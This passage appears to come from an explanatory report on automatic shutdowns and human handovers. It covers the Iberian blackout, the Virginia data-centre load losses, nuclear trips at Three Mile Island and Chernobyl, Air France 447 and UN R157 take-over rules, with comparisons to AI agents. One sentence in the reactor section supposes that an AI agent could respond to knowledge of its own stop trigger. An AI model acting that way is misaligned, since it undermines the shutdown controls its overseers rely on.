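| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The links to Morocco and the ordinary lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | All remaining demand |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing some reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage for the others and pushed them closer to their own limits. The first five rows total just over 2,500 MW, and by the end the two countries had lost about 31,500 MW of demand, according to Digital Substation.

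### Eighty-four seconds, and two hours before them

The final collapse came 84 seconds after the voltage began to climb. The loss of synchronism came only 22 seconds after the Granada trip, and the last two groups of plants disconnected within about two seconds of each other. Only about 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was in use at 12:32, so operators could still connect more, but they had to decide on each one and connect it by hand. They had taken some of the unused reactors out of service minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly pushed the voltage down.

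The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. It suggests that so many changes can outpace the software operators use to predict how the grid will respond. The review was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an obvious interest in who is blamed. Its point about workload still seems fair, and it is consistent with the panel's own recommendation to automate the reactors.

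People had time to act earlier in the day. A power station in Andalusia that should have helped to control the voltage had dropped out the evening before, and another station covered for it overnight. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the Spanish operator ran its security checks in the morning and decided that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The useful decisions therefore had to come before 12:32, while the voltage was variable but still within Spanish limits.

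### Were the disconnections false trips?

Very high voltage can damage a generator, so disconnecting it is the safe choice for its owner. Most of Europe keeps 400-kilovolt (kV) grids between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kV. It required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so a plant could follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the grid operator was allowed to use.

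Some plants disconnected even earlier. The Granada transformer disconnected when the main grid was at 417.9 kV, which is within the normal range everywhere in Europe, because its protection measured the voltage on the 220 kV side, where it was too high. Enlit World reports that the panel pointed to limits measured away from the point where a plant joins the grid. The panel also found settings below the required voltage, and others that disconnected a plant instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. A Spanish government inquiry had already called some of the disconnections "apparently improper", according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

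Some caution is in order because, in October 2025, the panel still did not know why most of the plants in the last group had disconnected, and several Spanish companies had been slow to hand over data. In its final report, the panel treats the sequence as a cascade caused by high voltage, which the timing supports. The number of plants that were breaking the rules matters more for the courts than for the design of pauses. For the grid, the Granada trip was a false one, but by 12:33:18 a plant that disconnected may well have been facing a voltage that could damage it.

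The episode was also too short for the scales that grid operators use to classify incidents. Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The official scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

### Why load shedding could not help

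The load-shedding schemes in both countries worked as designed, but they responded to frequency, which fell sharply only after thousands of megawatts of generation had been lost. During the 79 seconds in which voltage was rising and plants were disconnecting, there was almost no drop in frequency to trigger load shedding.

Disconnecting customers may even have done harm. It reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage, and EPRI warns that load shedding sometimes worsens an overvoltage this way. Cutting off a neighbourhood also disconnects its rooftop solar panels, so the grid loses some supply as well as demand. It isn't clear how much either effect mattered in the final five seconds. The panel described existing defence plans as "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse".

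Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning, which slows any change in frequency. The panel tested this in simulations and found that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. Its main recommendations concern voltage:

| Weakness on 28 April | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Operators switched reactors by hand | Switch them automatically |
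| Solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to output | Have them respond to the voltage itself |
| The grid could run at voltages that let plants disconnect | Keep the 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV |
| Some plants disconnected too early or without a delay | Check protection settings, and investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation |
| Small solar systems disconnected at high voltage | Require them to stay connected through short episodes |
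| Load shedding responded mainly to frequency | Add responses to rapid changes in voltage |

Checking every unexpected trip on an ordinary day may be the cheapest of these recommendations, all of which are voluntary. A plant that disconnects too early on a quiet morning does no harm, so nobody has much reason to investigate, but the trip reveals a setting that could matter in a crisis. UKERC adds that the Spanish operator had already spotted the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for its regulator to approve new rules when the grid failed. In April 2026 Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage too.

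Restarting took until 12:22 a.m. in Portugal and about 4 a.m. in Spain. Engineers brought in power from France and Morocco and used black starts, in which a power station starts without outside supply and builds a small working grid around itself. Several of these small grids collapsed. Solar plants that nobody could control came back as soon as their lines were live and upset the balance between supply and demand. Voice links also failed at some power stations and local network companies. The panel wants operators to rehearse black starts every three years and to have telephone links that work for 24 hours without mains power.

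### Virginia's data centres and the three-dip rule

The events in Northern Virginia began with grid customers, when data centres drawing hundreds of megawatts switched to backup power at once. Data centres use batteries and backup generators to protect their computers when the voltage from the grid drops. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by NERC, the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards, describes the incident.

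At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so the equipment automatically reconnects a line after disconnecting it. Here it tried three times from each end of the line. Because the fault was permanent, nearby customers had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

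How a data centre responds to a dip depends on its equipment:

- Most battery systems take over for the length of the dip and then hand the load back to the grid by themselves.
- Systems that combine a flywheel with a diesel engine usually stay on their own power until somebody switches them back.
- Some data centres count the dips, typically to three within a minute, and then stay on backup power until staff reconnect them by hand.

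NERC staff later called the counting rule "3 strikes you're out" in a set of slides (NERC, 2025). The rule makes sense for a single site, because three dips in a minute suggest that something is wrong with the grid, and batteries last only a short time. *AgentCity*'s full stop after repeated freezes follows the same logic.

At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of data centre load disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours, bringing the total disconnected to about 1,500 MW. The frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 Hz, and the voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal until operators switched off equipment that was supporting it. The operators kept the grid stable, but only the data centres' staff could reconnect the load. NERC pointed out that if everyone had reconnected at the same time, the sudden demand could have caused another problem.

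The line's reconnection rule and the data centres' counting rule both worked as their owners intended, but nobody had compared the two. On NERC's timings, the line would never have produced three dips within 60 seconds if it had waited slightly more than a minute between attempts to reconnect. A longer wait would also have kept the line out of use for longer after an ordinary fault, but NERC now advises operators to consider loads such as data centres when they set the timing.

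### Larger losses and slower rules

A similar event on 17 February 2025 removed about 1,500 MW in the same area, according to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States. NERC's chief engineer put the figure at 1,800 MW, as quoted in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

On 22 July 2026 the loss was more than twice as large. A mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and the protection system cleared the fault normally. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the net loss at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 per cent of the demand it was serving. Operators cut generation and restored the balance in nine minutes, within the 30 that the standards allow. These findings are preliminary. Emanuel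 Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid".

The second group makes this event more worrying than the one in 2024. In 2024 many data centres disconnected because the same dips reached them all at once, but no disconnection caused another. In 2026 the first disconnections caused more. The Iberian cascade worked the same way, except that Spain lost mostly generators and Virginia lost customers. The frequency fell in Spain and rose in Virginia, while the voltage rose in both.

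Some cryptocurrency mining sites have also cut their demand during faults that the grid cleared normally, and NERC (2026) announced a review of them. PJM (2026) says that the rules for connecting new kinds of customer may need to change. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year. These standards will not cover which voltage dips a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting, and PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

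### When many units share a limit

A pause that protects one unit can harm the system when many units share a limit. Suppose each of ten plants holds the voltage down by 0.5 kV, and all of them disconnect at 435 kV. A disturbance that raises the voltage to 435 kV disconnects all ten, and the voltage ends at 440 kV. If their limits are instead 435 kV, 436 kV and so on up to 444 kV, the same disturbance disconnects only one plant, because the voltage then rises to 435.5 kV, which is below the next limit.

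Giving plants different limits does not always stop a cascade, though. The cascade stops only if each disconnection raises the voltage by less than the distance to the next limit. If each plant holds the voltage down by 1.5 kV, the first disconnection raises it to 436.5 kV, which is past the second plant's limit. The second raises it to 438 kV, past the next two limits, and soon all ten plants have disconnected.

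Spain's plants already had different disconnection settings, but they still tripped. Many had limits below the required voltage, which made the first trips more likely. Grid engineers therefore prefer to require every unit to tolerate a disturbance of a given size for a given time, and to stagger limits only above that level. Wind and solar equipment in PJM's area had earlier disconnected during minor disturbances, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines in 2019.

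Data centre owners have little reason to volunteer to stay connected during a fault, because doing so puts their computers at some risk while the benefit goes to everyone on the grid. Single-stock pauses can involve a similar conflict between one fund's investors and the rest of the market. Someone responsible for the whole system therefore has to set the minimum requirements, and it is cheaper to set them early. David Souder of PJM said, "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system".

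## Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown that gives operators time to think

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat for days after it shuts down, so its automatic systems must stop the nuclear reaction quickly and then keep the reactor cool while people work out what has happened. The usual design rule is that the plant must stay safe without operator action for the first half-hour. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the automatic systems kept the reactor cool until the operators overrode them. At Chernobyl in 1986, the shutdown itself probably made the accident far worse.

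### Four channels and a vote

In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing enough rods into the core stops this chain reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training manual *Reactor Protection System* (2008) describes one design that does this automatically. The design has ten triggers, including high power, a fast rise in power during start-up, low coolant flow, high coolant pressure and low water in the steam generators, where the reactor's heat boils water for the turbine.

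Four separate channels, each with its own sensors and power supply, take these measurements. The reactor shuts down if any two channels measure the same quantity past its limit, so one high-pressure reading and one low-flow reading don't trigger a shutdown. A shutdown cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold the rods above the core, and the rods fall. They also fall if the protection system loses all its power.

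The benefit of voting is easy to calculate. Suppose each channel fails to respond to 1 per cent of real emergencies and wrongly signals one in 1 per cent of normal checks, and that channels fail independently (invented figures):

| Arrangement | Missed trips per million emergencies | False trips per million checks |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two channels | 100 | 19,900 |
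| Two out of three | 298 | 298 |
| Two out of four | 4 | 592 |

If either of two channels can shut the reactor down, missed trips become rare but false trips nearly double. Requiring signals from two of three channels reduces both. The fourth channel mainly helps with testing, because staff can take one channel out of service and still have two out of three. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes another common arrangement, two pairs of sensors, that also keeps one faulty sensor from shutting down the reactor.

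The table holds only if the sensors fail independently. If a technician sets all four wrongly in the same way, the vote will not help. Designers reduce this risk by keeping the channels apart. In another design that the NRC describes, the channels are electrically isolated and physically separated.

The high-power trigger also deals with slow drift, which single-stock price bands and *AgentCity*'s moving baseline can miss. In the NRC's example, the limit is set about 10 percentage points above the reactor's current power, up to a maximum of 106.5 per cent of full power. The limit falls automatically with power, but an operator has to press a button to raise it. If power rises, an alarm sounds before the reactor reaches the limit. Power therefore cannot keep creeping upwards unless a person repeatedly approves the increase.

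### Why the stopped reactor is still dangerous

The rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and go on releasing heat as they decay. A textbook approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, estimates how much:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

Here P₀ is the power before the shutdown, P is the heat still being released, t is the time since the shutdown in seconds, and T is how long the reactor had been running. For a reactor that produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year, the formula gives:

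| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 6% | 181 MW |
| One hour | 1% | 30 MW |
| One day | 0.4% | 13 MW |

The formula is rough, and more detailed calculations give a figure closer to 1.5 per cent after an hour. Even 30 MW can boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, its level eventually drops below the top of the fuel, which then overheats and breaks up. A reactor therefore reaches a safe state only when its chain reaction has stopped and the remaining heat is being reliably removed.

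### The half-hour rule

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains the rule in a guide for its inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). For faults that develop quickly, safety systems should start automatically, and no human action should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes. This period begins when control room staff learn that a safety system is needed. European regulators set the same period for existing reactors but count from the beginning of the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

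When a design relies on operators after that, the safety case has to satisfy a version of the first time condition:

the longer of 30 minutes and the time to understand the fault and plan + time to act < time by which the safety system must start

Suppose a pump must start within 50 minutes of the first alarm, and the operators need 20 minutes to decide what to do and ten minutes to do it. The designer may not assume that they begin acting at 20 minutes, only at 30, so the pump starts at 40 minutes, with ten to spare. If the operators need 45 minutes to understand the fault, the design fails because the pump can't start until at least 55 minutes after the alarm.

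During the first half-hour, operators may still start a safety system early or try to repair one that has failed. But ONR expects a design to prevent them from switching off or weakening a safety system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. This part of the rule is the most relevant to the Three Mile Island accident.

The 1984 version of the main American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, set simple timing requirements with generous margins, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. Designers used them early on to decide whether an operator could start a safety system or it had to start automatically. The current version, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and keeping track of the time each action needs.

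Some newer designs aim to give operators much longer. Westinghouse claims that its AP1000 reactor can go 72 hours without operator action, using gravity and natural circulation to move cooling water. By the formula above, removing the heat from a 3,000 MW reactor after shutdown by boiling water would take about 37 tonnes in the first 30 minutes and about 1,500 tonnes over 72 hours. Designers can therefore calculate in advance how much water they need to give people a certain amount of time to think.

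### Where the 30 minutes came from

There is little evidence for exactly 30 minutes. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would give a different answer for each plant and fault. The rule is based on the premise that mistakes are most likely just after an accident begins, when operators are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand.

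The NRC tried to estimate the value of a time rule for operators. In *Item B-17*, it assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. Under those assumptions, automating an early action would make failure 100 times less likely. But the NRC thought a better analysis might change its ratio of benefits to costs by a factor of ten to 100 in either direction. It eventually closed the issue without new requirements because plants had improved their simulators, training and emergency procedures.

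So half an hour is a convention, much like the 15 minutes of a market-wide trading halt. It is probably sensible for a fault that operators can recognise, but operators who have misunderstood the plant may need far longer.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor was running at 97 per cent power. Less heat was now leaving the reactor, so pressure rose in the cooling system and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve should have closed again seconds later, but it stuck open.

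| Time since the first pump stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The control rods drop, and the chain reaction all but stops within another second |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but stays open |
| 2 minutes | Two emergency pumps start by themselves and add about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute |
| About 4½ minutes | An operator stops one pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
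| 5½ minutes | Water starts turning to steam inside the reactor's cooling system |
| 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes | Operators switch off the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking because steam is passing through them |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve and end the leak |
| About 2 hours 50 minutes | As much as two-thirds of the core may be above the water |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restart the emergency pumps at high flow, but only for 18 minutes |

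The operators cut the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. They judged this from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that controls the pressure. In normal conditions a high level there meant the system was full, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. But steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators should have recognised from the falling pressure that there was a leak.

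Over the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, or 320 a minute, including some that the operators drained on purpose. The emergency pumps had been adding water about three times as fast as the system was losing it, but the operators cut the flow to less than a third of the loss rate. If they had left the pumps alone, the stuck valve would have been little more than a nuisance.

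The control room made the mistake harder to notice. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one of the operators later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. A light showed that the electrical signal holding the relief valve open had stopped, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The pipe below the valve was hot enough to indicate a leak, but they discounted this because a small leak had made it run hot before. An alarm that is often on can lead operators to miss a fault, even when nobody has switched it off.

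Nobody is sure who solved the problem. One operator gave two accounts of why they closed the backup valve: a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, or the operators had run out of other ideas. If the first account is right, it helped that the supervisor had not spent two hours believing the wrong explanation. Pilots also sometimes believe a wrong explanation after an autopilot hands back control.

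The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* attributed the accident to a mixture of human, institutional and mechanical failures, and found that the operators' training had left them unprepared. That seems fairer than blaming the operators alone, since they did much of what they had learned to do. Still, the automatic shutdown had given them time and the automatic cooling was giving them more, but they reduced the cooling, which led to the damage. A rule that safety must not depend on operators for 30 minutes would not have stopped them, but the companion rule, which keeps operators from weakening a working safety system, probably would have for as long as pressure stayed low enough to require cooling.

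The accident caused no deaths or injuries among workers or nearby residents, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, but it led to sweeping changes in training and control-room design. When the NRC closed its study of operator timing, it listed symptom-based procedures among the improvements. These let operators respond to what they can measure, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the fault. This shortens the time needed for diagnosis, the step that went wrong at Three Mile Island.

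### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl an operator started the shutdown by pressing a button, but an automatic trip would have moved the same rods. The main account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). It revised the group's 1986 report, which had relied on a Soviet account that mostly blamed the operators.

The flaw was in the rods involved, each of which had a section that absorbed neutrons and a section of graphite hanging below it. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water both above and below it. As the rod began to move down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel before the absorbing section had got far into the core. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, the reaction sped up at the bottom, while the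 absorbing section slowed it at the top.

A rod that started partly inserted would have done much less harm. But early on 26 April 1986, the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods to keep the reactor running at low power for a turbine test. A later calculation put the remaining margin at the equivalent of eight inserted rods, below the minimum of 15. The operators probably didn't know this. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update it. They also thought the margin was there to help them control the reactor, and didn't know that a low margin could make the shutdown dangerous.

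Another weakness of the reactor was that the reaction could speed up as more of its cooling water turned to steam, which produced more heat and more steam. The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. and slowed four of the eight coolant pumps. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button. Alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. Calculations reported by a Soviet commission suggest that power rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. Fuel channels burst and the rods jammed about halfway down.

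The shutdown therefore failed the first time condition, and it probably made the danger worse at first. Engineers had discovered the flaw in 1983 at another Soviet plant, Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. Many people apparently thought the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never arise.

After the accident, the Soviet authorities told the IAEA's advisers that they had made the shutdown faster, put the margin on display in the control room and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

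### What is still disputed about Chernobyl

Pressing the button may not have started the surge. The Soviet commission thought it did, because it found no sign of a surge in the 36 seconds of the test before the button was pressed. It also cited an earlier study of 13 possible causes, which found that only the rod effect was consistent with the recorded data. The other main view is that the slowing pumps had already let more water boil, and that the rods at most added to a surge already under way. INSAG called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but did not claim to know what came first.

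It is also unclear why the operators pressed the button. The Soviet commission could not establish the reason, and found that none of the recorded measurements had required them to intervene. They may have been ending the test as planned, or reacting to something that alarmed them.

People have argued about blame ever since. INSAG dropped several of its earlier accusations against the operators but still thought some of their actions were badly judged, especially changing the test on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the regulations had allowed some of the conditions INSAG criticised. He argued that nobody should have been allowed to run a reactor that could explode in conditions its operators couldn't avoid. He had a personal interest in that conclusion, but INSAG's findings about the rods support part of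 it. The chairman of the Soviet commission later told the same magazine that the reactor's designers had refused to give him recorded data and the operators' logs, which may be one reason the dispute has lasted.

The order of events matters less for the design of shutdown systems. As INSAG pointed out, the rods could have caused the accident, and that was reason enough to fix them even if they did not cause it.

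### What reactors have that markets and AI agents often lack

A reactor is usually operated by one company, which can shut down all of it and is responsible for cooling it afterwards. By contrast, a share may trade on a dozen venues with different owners, and an AI agent may send instructions to systems that its developer does not control.

The physics is also understood well enough for engineers to calculate how much heat a reactor will give off after shutdown from the power it was running at. They can then work out how much water is needed to give operators half an hour to think, whereas nobody can calculate how many shares investors will want to sell after a 15-minute halt. There is also no magnet effect, because a reactor doesn't react to the prospect of a shutdown. An AI agent conceivably could if it had information about its own trigger.

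Reactor operators practise responding to faults. The European rule allows a design to rely on operators in the first 30 minutes only if they have clear written procedures and regularly practise them in a full simulator. Three Mile Island shows why this practice must include confusing faults as well as textbook ones. Most investors, by contrast, have never practised for a market-wide halt, and a company's staff may never have taken over from a group of AI agents in the middle of a task.

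Finally, engineers can test both the shutdown and what follows it. The NRC's manual describes how staff test each part of the shutdown system, from the sensors to the switches that release the rods, while the reactor is running. At Chernobyl, the important test would have been checking what the rods did when nearly all of them started from the top. The equivalent for an AI agent is to stop it halfway through a payment or a software update and check what state the payment or update is left in.

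## Aircraft and cars: giving control back to a person at short notice

Reactor designers can plan for half an hour in which nobody has to act. An airliner's autopilot may return control to its pilots instantly, and an automated car on a motorway may give its driver about ten seconds to take over. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its pilots think, and a car that stops in the wrong place creates a new danger.

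### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from its recorders, which searchers recovered almost two years after the crash.

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, so the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot and the automatic control of engine thrust then switched off. Switching off was correct, because an autopilot shouldn't fly on speeds that may be wrong. The captain had left for a rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

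| Time since the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon begins to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other says "we've lost the speeds" |
| About 30 seconds | The speed display on the left is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
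| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The engines worked normally throughout, and the control surfaces responded to the pilots' inputs. At first the aircraft needed only modest corrections. It would nearly have held its height by itself, but somebody had to keep the wings level and add a little thrust to maintain speed. Instead, the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly held it up.

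The crew had much less than four minutes to save the flight. Within a minute of the handover, according to the BEA, the aircraft had left the range in which it could fly safely. After about two minutes, only a very determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered it.

### Why the crew did not understand

The flight computers had detected the blocked probes, but no cockpit message identified that fault. The screen listed its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and a change in the control mode. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to worry about flying too fast. They had practised the procedure for unreliable speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but no messages appeared in that exercise, and neither pilot called for the procedure during the flight.

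The cockpit alarms made things worse. An altitude alert rang for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and the pilots may not have recognised the stall warning through it. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, because the computers then treated their readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid. Lowering the nose, the correct response to a stall, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the co-pilot seems to have responded to the warning by raising the nose again, which stopped it.

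At Three Mile Island, a supervisor who arrived late may have found the leak that others had missed. The captain of Air France 447 had little chance of identifying the problem on his flight, because he came back to a cockpit full of alarms and two colleagues who could not explain what had happened.

Other crews had reacted in similar ways. In the earlier cases of lost speed readings that BEA studied, pilots never applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Because those aircraft stayed close to their paths, Airbus, Air France and the regulators believed that the procedure kept the risk under control, although crews weren't using it.

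### What changed in training

Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. That summer Air France added a simulator session that covered high-altitude flight in the degraded control mode, an approach to a stall and a landing without speed readings. BEA later asked European regulators to require regular practice of this kind and to add surprise to training, because pilots generally knew which failure a simulator session would contain.

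EASA, the European aviation regulator, gave airlines until May 2016 to introduce training in preventing and recovering from a loss of control. According to *Upset prevention and recovery training*, a 2018 regulation then made this training compulsory in courses for new airline pilots. The training fills the most obvious gap in pilots' preparation, but surprise is harder to train for, because a pilot who enters a simulator expects something to go wrong.

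The BEA also recommended that regulators consider a dedicated message for unreliable speeds and a direct display of the wings' angle to the air. The message seems particularly worthwhile because the computers already had the information. Air France removed one cause of the handover by replacing the probes on its A330s and A340s, and had modified the first aircraft two days before the crash.

In 2023 a French court cleared Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the crash, but an appeal court convicted both in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The appeal court called them "solely and entirely responsible for the crash", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. Airbus (2026) is appealing to France's highest court, so the verdict is not final.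 Still, a manufacturer can't safely assume that courts will hold the last person at the controls responsible.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 26 years before the crash. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from the cockpit. She argued that designers automate what they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks include taking over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

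Bainbridge gives several reasons why people will do this badly:

- **Lost practice.** Manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may overcorrect like a beginner, and then can't tell whether the process is misbehaving or his own actions are at fault.
- **No picture of the present.** People who control a process by hand carry a running sense of its state and where it is heading. Some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build this up. Someone who must act at once has to decide without it.
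- **Poor attention.** Even a motivated person can't watch a screen on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- **Hidden faults.** An automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can, so people first learn of the fault when it is already out of control.

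Air France 447 largely fits this pattern. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but had made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, and airline pilots hardly ever flew by hand at cruising height. However, nobody had taught him to fly by hand at that height, so he had never had the skill rather than losing it through disuse. Bainbridge anticipated this too, warning that the first generation of automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand and that their successors would lack those skills.

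Her remedies depend on how quickly things go wrong. If stopping is simple and causes little loss, the system should stop automatically. An aircraft has to be kept stable instead. If a fault develops within seconds, the response must be automatic too, and if no reliable response exists and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system. When a fault develops more slowly, people can "buy time" with a few responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. For Air France 447, that would have meant holding a known nose angle and thrust setting while working out what had failed.

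This practice costs money, and the need for it grows as automation improves, because a system that rarely fails gives people little experience of failure. Bainbridge didn't think creating artificial failures during normal work would solve this, because operators would stop trusting the system. She was arguing from a small number of studies, and one accident can't prove her right. It also doesn't follow that people would do better without automation. But a 2017 reassessment with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation*, found her objections still unresolved.

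### Ten seconds on a motorway

A lane-keeping system in a car can keep driving while it signals for help. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for systems that steer and control speed on motorway-type roads. The original 2021 version covered speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), later amendments raised the maximum to 130 and added provisions for changing lanes. They took effect in January 2023.

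While such a system is on, it drives instead of the person, who may be looking at something else. A handover then works as follows:

1. The system issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. The car's screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving.
2. The system keeps driving while it waits. If the driver takes control, it switches off.
3. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill. It may not begin this until at least ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe fault.

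At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. The design works fairly well if the driver has fallen asleep, although a stationary car on a motorway is dangerous, especially if it cannot reach the hard shoulder.

The ten seconds help only if drivers use them to look around, and a driver who responds too quickly may be less safe. Grabbing the wheel after two seconds, before looking properly at the traffic, switches off the system and cancels the automatic stop that would otherwise have followed.

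### How quickly drivers take over, and how well

Researchers have measured many such handovers, often in driving simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner on average when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a handover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. Holding a phone or looking at another task slowed them down. Age had no consistent effect.

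Average take-over times can mislead designers because the slowest drivers are the ones at risk. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals may take far longer than the averages they collected, and that collisions come from the outliers. The meta-analysis also found that the average and the spread rise together. As an invented example, suppose take-over times average three seconds with a standard deviation of two, and follow a skewed (log-normal) curve with a long tail of slow drivers. About one driver in 90 will take longer than ten seconds. If a distracting task doubles both figures, the average is still only six seconds, but about one driver in eight will take longer than ten. The share of drivers who take over too late can therefore grow much faster than the average time.

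Drivers can also put their hands on the wheel faster than they can understand the traffic. The meta-analysis measured only how long people took to take over, but a separate review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, also looked at how well they controlled the car afterwards. The time available, repeated practice, handheld tasks and silent failures (in which the car gives no warning) affected both. Fatigue, alcohol and trust in the system also affected how well people controlled the car, so a tired driver might take the wheel promptly and still drive badly.

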